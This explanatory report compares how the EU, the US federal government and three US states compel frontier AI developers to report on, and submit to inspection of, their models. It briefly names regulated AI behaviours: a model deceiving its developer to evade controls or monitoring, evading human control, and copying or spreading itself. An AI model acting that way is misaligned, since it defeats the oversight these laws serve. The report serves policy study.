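# Legal powers to compel information from AI developers and to inspect their models: the European Union, the United States and other jurisdictions

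## What the powers are, and how checking differs from receiving a report

Several governments now require the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to report on how they train, test and secure those models. The legal powers behind these reports vary widely in strength. A statute may require a developer, meaning a company that builds a model, to publish a safety document or to notify an agency after an accident. It may also let officials demand internal records, test the model themselves or enter the company's offices, and impose fines or restrict sales if the company does not comply. Only some of these powers let a government check what a developer says rather than just receive its statement.

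A developer about to release a new model might tell a government that the model failed a dangerous-capability test, meaning that it gave nothing useful when the developer's staff asked it for help with making a biological weapon. How could the government find out whether this is true?

The statement contains a claim about the past (staff ran this test on this model and got this result) and a claim about the model (it cannot give such help). The first can be true without establishing the second, because an honest developer may have run a weak test, with only a handful of attempts or on an early version. It may also have tested a version trained to refuse such requests, in which case staff measured the refusals and learned little about the underlying ability. The first claim can also be false, if a dishonest developer ran a good test and misreported the result.

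### The basic terms

Training a model means letting a computer adjust a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model produces useful output. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is a convenient basis for a legal threshold because a developer knows it early. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, training needs so much planning that companies can tell before it ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

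In the United States, state laws impose duties on developers of frontier models. California's statute, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines these as models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later training such as fine-tuning. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition. All three impose the heavier duties only on developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

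The European Union (EU) regulates a wider category. Its AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks competently, and adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm associated with the most advanced models. The compute threshold for this group is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below it. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the developers, which EU law calls "providers".

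A safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The state laws turn this policy into a legal document and tie it to catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In the opening case, the framework would presumably describe how the developer tests whether a model can help with weapons and what the developer does if it can.

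An incident report is a notice that a developer sends after something has gone wrong. The three state laws recognise four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

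A worrying test result is not on the list, so if the model had passed the weapons test, the developer would not have to file an incident report for that alone.

A model evaluation is a test of the model itself that an authority runs or commissions. Developers also call their own tests evaluations, but an official who only reads a developer's results has not evaluated the model.

### Five kinds of power

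The lightest power is the standing duty to report, which legally requires a developer to publish or file information at set times or after set events, without being asked. In the opening case, California would require a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results no later than the day of release. The developer writes that summary and may black out passages to protect, for example, trade secrets or cybersecurity. It also has wide freedom over the content. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and simply required developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

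In an information demand, the authority takes the initiative and orders or asks a named company to provide documents or answer questions. The EU version is in Article 91 of the AI Act. The authority can ask about the exact details that a published summary leaves vague, such as which version of the model the staff tested, how many attempts they made, and what the model wrote in reply.

A model evaluation lets the authority examine the model itself as well as the developer's documents. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model, and allows the Commission to appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. An evaluator who has only the public product will meet the same refusals as any customer, but one who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing and then test what it can do. The European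 Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) accordingly states that a decision may require access to weights and hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the company's own employees have.

On-site inspection means that officials enter a company's premises to examine records, equipment or staff practice. In the opening case, they could look for the test logs on the company's own machines and talk to the people who ran the test, ideally before anyone had prepared an answer. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's market-surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, may enter business premises and carry out unannounced inspections. Those powers concern AI systems, the finished products in which a model is one component. The article adds that the AI Office has "similar powers" over developers of models with systemic risk. That claim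 needs some caution, because the European Commission's own list of the AI Office's powers contains requests for information, evaluations, corrective measures and fines, but does not mention entry to premises.

Unlike the other four powers, penalties and market restrictions produce no evidence themselves. They support those powers by imposing consequences for silence, refusal and lies. Under *Article 101*, for instance, the European Commission can fine a developer that withholds documents or access to a model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

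### Receiving and checking

An authority checks a developer's claim when it obtains evidence that the developer did not select or write for it. An authority that has only the developer's own account has received the claim without checking it, however long and detailed that account is.

Receiving a report still has some value. A published statement commits the developer to a version of events, and the California law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. To prove that a statement is false, the state's Attorney General needs other evidence, which an employee might provide. The same law protects staff with risk duties who take certain concerns to the Attorney General, and the company does not select the evidence they hand over. However, the state cannot order such a disclosure or decide when it comes,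 so getting one depends more on luck than on legal power.

A developer can select more than the documents it hands over. Most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of these companies. When assessors see non-public material, the developer can substantially influence when they look, what they look at and what they publish. So if the developer in the opening case adds that an outside laboratory has confirmed its result, the government has some further evidence, but it would want to know who set the laboratory's questions and which version of the model the laboratory received.

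Illinois's yearly audit is harder to classify because an auditor does the checking and the state receives a report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's commentary, presents the audit as a move from documents that developers write to independent verification. In the engrossed text of the bill, which predates the governor's signature, the developer hires and pays the auditor, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees all materials reasonably necessary for the job, unredacted, but the state gets the report with the developer's redactions. The audit concerns compliance with the law's transparency duties and the developer's own framework. It could establish that the developer ran a weapons test it had promised to run, but the text does not require the auditor to test whether the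 model can help with a weapon.

Three questions help to place any power on this scale.

1. Who chooses the evidence? The developer chooses nearly everything in a published report. In a model evaluation, the authority can write the test questions itself.
2. Can the authority reach the underlying record or the model? A summary of a test is one step away from the raw outputs, and the outputs are one step away from the model that produced them.
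3. What follows a refusal or a falsehood? If the penalty is small compared with what the truth would cost the developer, a wide power may yield little.

An authority can use its powers over a model only if it knows that the model exists and whom to ask about it. In the opening case it knows this because the developer has announced the model. But companies also run models that they never release, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators cannot independently determine which of these exist, what they can do or how staff use them. California and New York respond by requiring developers to submit confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but developers write these summaries themselves.

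### Why a demand for documents falls in between

Suppose the government now asks for the test protocol, the raw outputs, the record of which model version the staff used, and the internal messages about the result. Most of these records existed before the request, and employees wrote them to do their jobs. An engineer who noted that the model got halfway through the task had no reason to phrase it for an official. The demand is therefore partly a check, because it can expose a gap between what the company knew and what it reported.

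The company, however, carries out the search. Its staff or lawyers decide where to look, which messages fall within the request and when the answer is complete. An official who receives 400 pages cannot tell if one is missing unless another document refers to it. Article 91 of the EU AI Act addresses this weakness through liability, but cannot remove it. The provider "shall supply" the information the European Commission requests, and its lawyers may do so on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

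Article 91 covers two kinds of material, which are not equally useful for checking. The first is the documentation that the AI Act requires developers to draw up. Developers write it knowing that the AI Office may read it, so a government that requests only this documentation does little more than receive a report. The second is "any additional information" necessary to assess compliance, which appears broad enough to cover logs and internal messages. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes the same problem with developer-written documentation in copyright supervision: the AI Office relies on developers to report their data sources and filters, reads the documentation on request or during an investigation, and has no continuous monitoring to confirm that the filters are in place.

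*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's powers as a graduated series, from requesting documents to evaluating models to requiring corrective measures. Article 92 makes part of this order mandatory. The AI Office may evaluate a model to assess compliance only if the information gathered under Article 91 was insufficient, though this condition doesn't apply to investigations of systemic risks. If the records in the opening case are insufficient, the AI Office could therefore test the model itself.

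The records would still be needed. A test in October can show what the model can do at that time, but the records are needed to check whether the developer ran the test it reported in June, and on which version.

### The main laws by date

- 30 October 2023, United States: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a statute on industry and national defence, to make developers report to the federal government; President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.
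- 13 June 2024, European Union: the Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025 and whose enforcement powers over their developers, as Christoph notes, apply from 2 August 2026.
- 29 September 2025, California: Governor Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), with effect from 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).
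- December 2025, New York: Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act and, on 27 March 2026, amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).
- 6 July 2026, Illinois: Governor Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

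## Reporting to the US government under the Defense Production Act, 2023 to 2025

The earliest scheme on that list, Executive Order 14110, lasted less than fifteen months. President Biden based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets federal officials demand records, question people under oath and inspect company premises. His order used only a small part of that power, requiring developers to send in reports. The Commerce Department's draft rule to carry it out added follow-up questions but no inspections.

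### What the Defense Production Act is

Congress passed the Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the President could direct industry towards military needs. The Act originally contained seven sets of powers, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In 1953 Congress renewed three of them and let the other four expire, including the powers to requisition property and to cap prices and wages.

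The Defense Production Act still consists of Titles I, III and VII, which the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes. Title I lets the President require companies to accept federal contracts and fulfill them before other customers' orders. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies for companies that expand the production of essential goods. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers, including the power to collect information.

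The Act's definition of national defence extends well beyond the armed forces to energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness, the protection of critical infrastructure and "any directly related activity". Under this broad definition, the first Trump administration and the Biden administration both invoked the Act during the COVID-19 pandemic, Biden later used it for clean energy, and the second Trump administration has used it for minerals and domestic energy.

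Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president find out what an industry can produce, which the president needs to know before trying to steer it.

### What section 705 allows

The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* contains the text of section 705, under the number 50 U.S.C. 4555. It entitles the President, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to do the following with respect to any person:

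- obtain information;
- require reports and the keeping of records;
- inspect books, records and other writings, premises or property;
- take sworn testimony.

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. The list therefore covers a standing duty to report, an information demand and an on-site inspection in one sentence of the statute. Testimony also lets an official question a person under oath, which none of these provides on its own. In the previous section's example, where a developer states that its model failed a weapons test, the official could choose what to ask the engineer who ran the test.

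Section 705 does not mention product testing. Officials could argue that model weights are "property" and that running a model is a way of inspecting them, but Congress presumably had factories and ledgers in mind when it chose that word. The text does not make clear whether the argument is correct.

The power covers only information that is necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act, although the President judges this "in his discretion". The President must also issue regulations to ensure that a competent authority defines the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it starts, and that no federal agency already has adequate data. Constitutional limits on searches also apply.

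A company can usually keep its original documents where they are if it gives the government a copy that it certifies under oath as true and correct, or agrees with the government on what the documents contain. The oath makes it riskier to alter a test log, but it offers less protection against leaving a log out, because it covers only the accuracy of the copy.

If someone refuses to obey a subpoena, the President can ask a federal district court to order that person to testify or produce the documents. The court can then punish continued refusal as contempt. This procedure covers only testimony and documents, so if a company refused to admit inspectors, the government would probably rely on section 706, which lets a court order compliance with any provision of the Act.

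Wilfully failing to comply with section 705 is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress last raised the maximum fine in 1992, from $1,000. A $10,000 fine is trivial for a company that can afford to train a frontier model, so the prison term is probably the greater deterrent, at least for the individuals who sign the answers.

Section 705 also protects the information that the government collects. If a company requests confidential treatment, or the President considers the information confidential, officials may not publish it unless the President determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum fine and prison term as a company employee who refuses to answer. A developer could therefore tell the government how it guards its model weights without revealing those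 details to potential thieves. But outside researchers would not see confidential reports, so only government staff could check them for errors.

### What the 2023 order required

Section 4.2 of the order contains the reporting duties and relies principally on the Defense Production Act (Covington, *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order*, 2023). Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from two groups (Federal Register, 2023).

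The first group was companies that were developing, or had shown an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, the individual numbers in the weights), trained on broad data and applicable in many contexts, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are:

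- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control through deception.

A model that someone could easily modify to do these things also counts, even if the developer has added safeguards for its customers, such as training the model to refuse such requests.

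Because nobody can apply such a definition with confidence before a model exists, the order set numerical thresholds for the Secretary to use until the department wrote its own. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that the state laws later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, presumably out of concern that a specialised biological model could be dangerous at a much smaller size.

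The second group, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. The order counted machines in a single data centre as a large cluster if a network of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them and they could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training takes longer because machines do not run at their theoretical maximum.

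Cluster reports could have given officials a modest way to check what developers told them. If a developer rented machines from a cloud company, the cloud company would have reported the cluster, so the developer would not have controlled that report. If a cloud company had reported a very large cluster and no developer had reported a large model, officials would have had a reason to ask who was using the cluster. This could have helped reveal an undeclared model, but not how a model performed in a test.

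In another part of section 4.2, Biden told the department to propose regulations that would have required cloud companies to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. This part was based on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and did not cover American developers.

Developers of dual-use models had to provide "information, reports, or records" on three subjects:

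1. their current and planned training, including the physical and digital security that protected the training process from sophisticated threats;
2. who owned and possessed the model weights, and how the company protected them;
3. how the model performed in relevant red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

Red-teaming is structured testing to find flaws, often by a dedicated team that uses an attacker's methods. The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, 270 days to write guidelines for such tests. Until NIST had written them, developers had to report the results of any red-team testing they had conducted in four areas: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model copying or spreading itself.

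Because of the words "has conducted", section 4.2 required a developer to report the result of the weapons test only if it had run the test, and did not order it to run one. A developer that had run the test would have had to report even a worrying result, which is more than the later state laws require through their incident reports.

Biden's stated aim in section 4.2 was to "ensure and verify" the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI, but all the listed information came from the companies themselves. The word "records" might have allowed officials to request original test logs, which would have let them check some of what companies reported. Elsewhere in the order, Biden told the Department of Energy to build tools for evaluating whether AI could generate outputs that represent nuclear, biological or chemical threats, but section 4.2 did not require companies to submit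 their models for testing with those tools.

### The survey and the proposed rule

The Commerce Department gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which already surveyed defence-related industries under section 705. On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use models. BIS asked them for the information listed in section 4.2.

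Biden had ordered reporting "on an ongoing basis", but a survey covers an industry at only one moment. On 9 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a proposed rule that would have made the reports routine. Its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), presented the rule as a way to assess defence-relevant capabilities at the frontier of AI research. The full proposal appeared in the Federal Register (2024) two days later, with a month for public comment.

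1. A company checks whether it is carrying out, or plans to carry out within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations. It does the same for acquiring or building a computing cluster above the threshold.
2. If so, it notifies BIS by email every quarter, on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. A notice sent in April covers plans up to the middle of October.
3. BIS sends the company detailed questions, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer all of them.
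4. If the notice or the answers are incomplete, BIS returns them, and the company has 14 days to submit a revised version. BIS can repeat this step until the submission is complete.
5. If BIS needs clarification of an answer, the company has seven days to provide it, though it can ask for more time.
6. When the company no longer has anything to report, it confirms this each quarter for seven quarters. After that it can stop until it crosses a threshold again.

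The questions had to cover the three subjects in the order, as well as other information about safety, reliability and national security risks, and BIS could add further topics. The rule went beyond a standing duty to report, because officials would learn from the first email that a model was coming, possibly months before training began, and could then ask about it in detail. BIS could have asked, for example, exactly how staff had run the weapons test.

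BIS also raised the order's networking threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines sit in a single data centre, which would have let an owner avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between two sites. It left biological models for a separate survey. The rule covered American citizens and permanent residents, entities organised under US law, including their foreign branches, and individuals located in the United States.

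The reporting burden was small. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that the new reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, this is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. At the time, the training threshold was higher than the computing power used to train all or virtually all models in use.

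### What officials could do with an answer they doubted

Under the proposed rule, a BIS official who doubted the developer's answers about the weapons test could return an incomplete answer or ask for clarification, but the company would write the new answer too. Neither procedure would expose a false answer that was complete and clear. The proposed section did not provide for officials to read the logs on the company's machines, interview its staff or test the model.

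The Defense Production Act would still have been available, so Congress would not have needed to pass a new law. BIS knew about the inspection power, because it quoted the inspection clause of section 705 in full when it explained its legal authority. To use that power, the government would have had to open a separate inquiry, define its scope and purpose, and make sure that no other agency had the data. It could then have issued a subpoena for the raw outputs, taken testimony from the engineers or sent inspectors to the company.

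One likely reason for the gap is that BIS built the scheme on its existing industrial surveys, which usually ask about employment, supply chains, finances, production, research spending and similar matters. A company has little to gain by misstating how many engineers it employs, and one wrong figure does limited damage to a study of a whole industry. But a truthful answer about dangerous capabilities could prevent a product launch, and a single false one could hide the most important fact. BIS would have asked about these capabilities using a method suited to routine business data.

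### Whether an industrial mobilisation law reaches commercial software

A policy paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, drew attention to Biden's use of a "Cold War–era law" for AI testing and reporting. The law's age is not itself a legal defect, but its purpose raises a more serious objection. Section 705 supports the administration of the Defense Production Act, which exists to secure supplies for the national defence. A developer that sells a chatbot to office workers is not making military equipment, and Biden was not trying to buy the chatbot. According to this objection, he needed a law on AI safety if he wanted to know whether the product was safe for the public, and Congress had not passed one.

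BIS relied on a sentence that Congress added to section 705 in 2003. It confirms that the President may collect information for "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support the national defence. Under it, the government can study an industry without buying anything from it. BIS already conducted industrial surveys under section 705, so a survey of AI developers had an established legal form.

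BIS then had to connect AI models to defence. It said that manufacturers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers use AI models to make their equipment more accurate and manoeuvrable, and that makers of satellites and radar use them to capture signals better. BIS argued that the government therefore needs to know how many American companies are building the strongest models and whether it should support more development. It also needs to know whether the models are reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them.

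BIS made a less direct argument for collecting red-team results on biological weapons. It wrote that foreign adversaries or non-state groups might use the models to develop weapons, and that the government needed the results to decide whether to invest in countermeasures or in safeguards against theft and misuse.

This reply seems strong for the reports on clusters, training plans and weight security, which describe what an industry can produce and how well it protects its products. It seems weaker for the weapons test, where the link to industrial capacity depends on investments the government might not make. The broad statutory definition of national defence helps BIS here, because it includes homeland security, and an attack with a biological weapon is plainly a matter of homeland security. That breadth also worries critics of the Act as a whole. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production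 Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects to an "ever-expanding definition of national defense", although he is criticising subsidies to favoured industries, not reporting by AI companies.

The industrial argument also limits what the government can do with the information. It supports a study and perhaps spending, but the sentence from 2003 gives no power to delay a release or make a developer fix a model. An official who learned of a dangerous result would have needed other authority to act on it. The scheme ended before any court could review a final version of the rule.

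### The revocation and what remained

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to a note in the U.S. Code, he did so through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, which also rescinded many other earlier orders.

The Commerce rule had not taken effect by then. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry based on a November 2024 copy, lists it as proposed and not finalised. Proposed rules are not binding, so developers never came under its quarterly reporting duty. The revocation then removed the instruction that had prompted the rule. BIS had also cited the Act and an older order that delegates the President's powers under it, so the department's general ability to survey industry did not depend on Biden's order.

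Trump's order could not repeal section 705, which makes the answers to the January 2024 survey confidential, so officials who disclosed them unlawfully would still risk prosecution. The section does not require the government to return or destroy information after an inquiry ends, so the government could legally keep what the companies had filed. But it lost the regular updates that would have kept the information useful, since a training plan from early 2024 reveals little about a model trained two years later.

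Whether a president could restart the reporting depends on whether section 705 is still in force. Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950. The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, and in November Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December 2025, the annual defence authorisation act extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the 2026 update of that report.

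The next extension was part of a stopgap spending law. Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of 2 August, moves the Act's expiry date to 11 December 2026. The Senate passed the spending bill by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). Trump signed it on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The version before the House, reproduced in the Congressional Record (2026), still had a division called "Authorizing Extensions". Assuming that section 2004 survived unchanged, the whole Act remains in force until 11 December.

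Section 705 may last longer than the rest of the Act. The President holds its powers while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", which appears to preserve them until December 2028 even if Congress does nothing. A company could dispute that reading, because the U.S. Code carries a note that section 705 terminates under the Act's general expiry clause, and the Congressional Research Service does not list it among the provisions exempt from that clause. Information demanded under section 705 must also serve the enforcement or administration of the Act, and there would be much less to administer once the main titles had expired.

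Congress therefore has a reason to act before the deadline but little time. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a crowded session after the November elections, with government funding and several other programmes expiring on the same day. The annual defence bill, which included the extension in 2025, had not reached the Senate floor.

A longer renewal is also pending in the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), which would extend the expiring provisions to 30 September 2031. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April. It would raise the maximum fine under section 705 from $10,000 to $100,000 and bar the President from using the section to obtain sensitive personal information. The committee of officials that reports on use of the Act would gain a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI. By mid-August, no senator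 had introduced a matching bill.

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which takes a different approach to the most capable models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it as expanding voluntary national security oversight without licences or mandatory approval before release. The order provides for classified government review of frontier models. It asks developers to share their models up to 30 days before release, down from a reported 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Officials who receive a model may be able to repeat the weapons test themselves, which Biden's scheme never provided for, but the developer can decline to take part.

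## State duties to publish and report: California, New York and Illinois

Since the federal scheme ended, compulsory reporting by AI developers in the United States has come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that share most of their wording. Each requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report with every new model and send certain information to state officials. All three let developers redact parts of what they publish, and none gives officials the right to demand the redacted text. New York's legislature originally passed a bill that included this right, but the amendments of March 2026 removed it.

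### What California makes developers publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a large developer to write a safety framework on ten subjects, publish it and comply with it. The subjects include:

- the thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the safeguards that the developer applies when a model reaches them;
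- the use of outside assessors;
- the security of unreleased model weights;
- the risks from the developer's own use of its models, including a model getting around oversight.

The developer sets its own thresholds. SB 53 requires it to describe how it "approaches" each subject, so a framework could mention testing whether a model helps with biological weapons but leave out how many attempts the testers make or which result would stop a release. The duty to comply with the framework may even encourage vagueness, because a company that promises 500 attempts and makes 50 has broken the law, and a violation would be hard to prove if it had promised only suitable testing.

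Developers must review the framework every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A developer could apparently loosen its framework, release a model under the looser version and publish that version a few weeks later.

The second public document is a transparency report, due no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must publish one, but those below the $500 million revenue threshold need only give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps taken under the framework. They may put all this in a system card, a document many developers already publish with a new model.

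The duty to publish information about a model begins when the developer makes the model available to someone else, so it doesn't cover a model that only the developer's own staff use. Giving a model to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation does not trigger the duty.

### What California officials receive in confidence

A large developer must send California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models every three months. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the Office in writing.

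The word "any" appears to cover only assessments the company has made. The company's framework must describe how it assesses internal risks, and the company must follow that framework, but SB 53 sets no minimum number of assessments. A company whose framework provides for one assessment a year might have nothing new to send in most quarters.

The other confidential filing is the incident report. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police rather than the Office, within 24 hours. The ordinary report would probably fit on a page, since it needs only four items: the date, why the event qualifies as an incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

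The Office must review these reports, but SB 53 gives it no express power to ask follow-up questions. A developer that later learns more may file an amended report but doesn't have to. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office, which gives it a source of evidence that developers don't control. But the Office has no duty to review those reports, and an outsider is unlikely to know about an incident inside a company.

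California could also stop receiving incident reports. The Office may designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that follows the federal rule then complies with the state duty, even if that rule does not require it to send reports to California. New York has a similar arrangement, but the developer must send the state a copy of each report when it files with the federal authorities.

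SB 53 was the only one of the three laws in force during 2026, and only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under it. From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce a yearly account of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must produce a similar account of reports from employees. Both accounts must be anonymised and aggregated. The original filings are exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist could learn that developers had reported three incidents but could not compare any of them with a company's public statements.

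### Who can read the blacked-out passages

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

SB 53 does not entitle any official to demand the redacted information. An Attorney General who thinks a redaction is excessive could presumably sue the company for failing to publish a compliant document, but would have to sue before reading the redacted passage. The alternative is a subpoena under general state law, which SB 53 leaves intact.

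The redaction clause applies to documents a developer publishes, so it does not seem to cover the confidential summaries. This makes little practical difference, because a developer writing its own summary can leave out whatever it would otherwise redact.

Even an unredacted copy would not show whether the developer reported the weapons test truthfully, because it would only be the full text of a document the developer wrote for publication. The test's raw outputs are a separate record, which SB 53 does not expressly require developers to keep.

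SB 53 lacks two requirements that were in SB 1047, the bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required a yearly independent audit from 1 January 2026. According to a summary on LegiPlex, a legislative tracking site, developers would also have had to give the Attorney General the unredacted audit report on request.

### New York before and after the amendments

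New York took a similar path with the RAISE Act, except that the governor signed the stricter bill before the legislature weakened it. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before releasing a model and to review the protocol every year. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that the developer also had to keep detailed testing records, and to keep an unredacted copy of the protocol for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The state would have received a redacted copy. The Attorney General could also have obtained the unredacted one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

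When Governor Hochul signed the bill that December, she objected that it imposed "broad compliance obligations" without "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. She had already agreed on changes with the legislature. The resulting amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53.

The amended law removes the Attorney General's access to unredacted protocols. Developers may redact on the same grounds as in California and must keep the full information for five years, but no clause lets an official see it. The amended law also drops the duty to keep detailed testing records and requires no independent audit.

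California and New York require frameworks to cover the same ten subjects, but a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. This gives New York's Attorney General a somewhat better argument against a framework that contains only generalities. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* nevertheless describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

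New York is also stricter about timing. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. California allows 15 days from discovery, and a company still investigating internally might argue that it hasn't yet discovered an incident. That argument is much harder to make under New York's reasonable-belief standard. New York's new office must also agree to any departure from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas a developer in California can choose a different schedule itself.

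The office sits within the Department of Financial Services and replaces the Attorney General as recipient of the reports. From 1 January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file with the office. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. It must also pay a share of the office's costs.

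The statement must give the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact persons. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, which will show who accepts that the law applies to them. The law doesn't specifically require the statement to name the company's models, but the office can require more information. The first contact person is responsible for "receiving inquiries" from the office and other government bodies, but the article does not expressly require anyone to answer those inquiries.

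The office's rule-making power could matter more. The office may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, and the article's examples include requiring developers to provide further information after an incident and to send their safety frameworks to the office. The right to redact covers documents that a developer publishes, so a rule requiring developers to send frameworks to the office could arguably require the unredacted text. A developer would probably reply that the legislature repealed official access in March 2026 and that an agency cannot restore it by regulation. Both readings seem possible, and the office has not yet tried to write such a rule.

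### What the state gets from the Illinois audit

Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring audits, but it limits what the state may read. Under the enacted text, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The text sets no deadline for completing the first audit.

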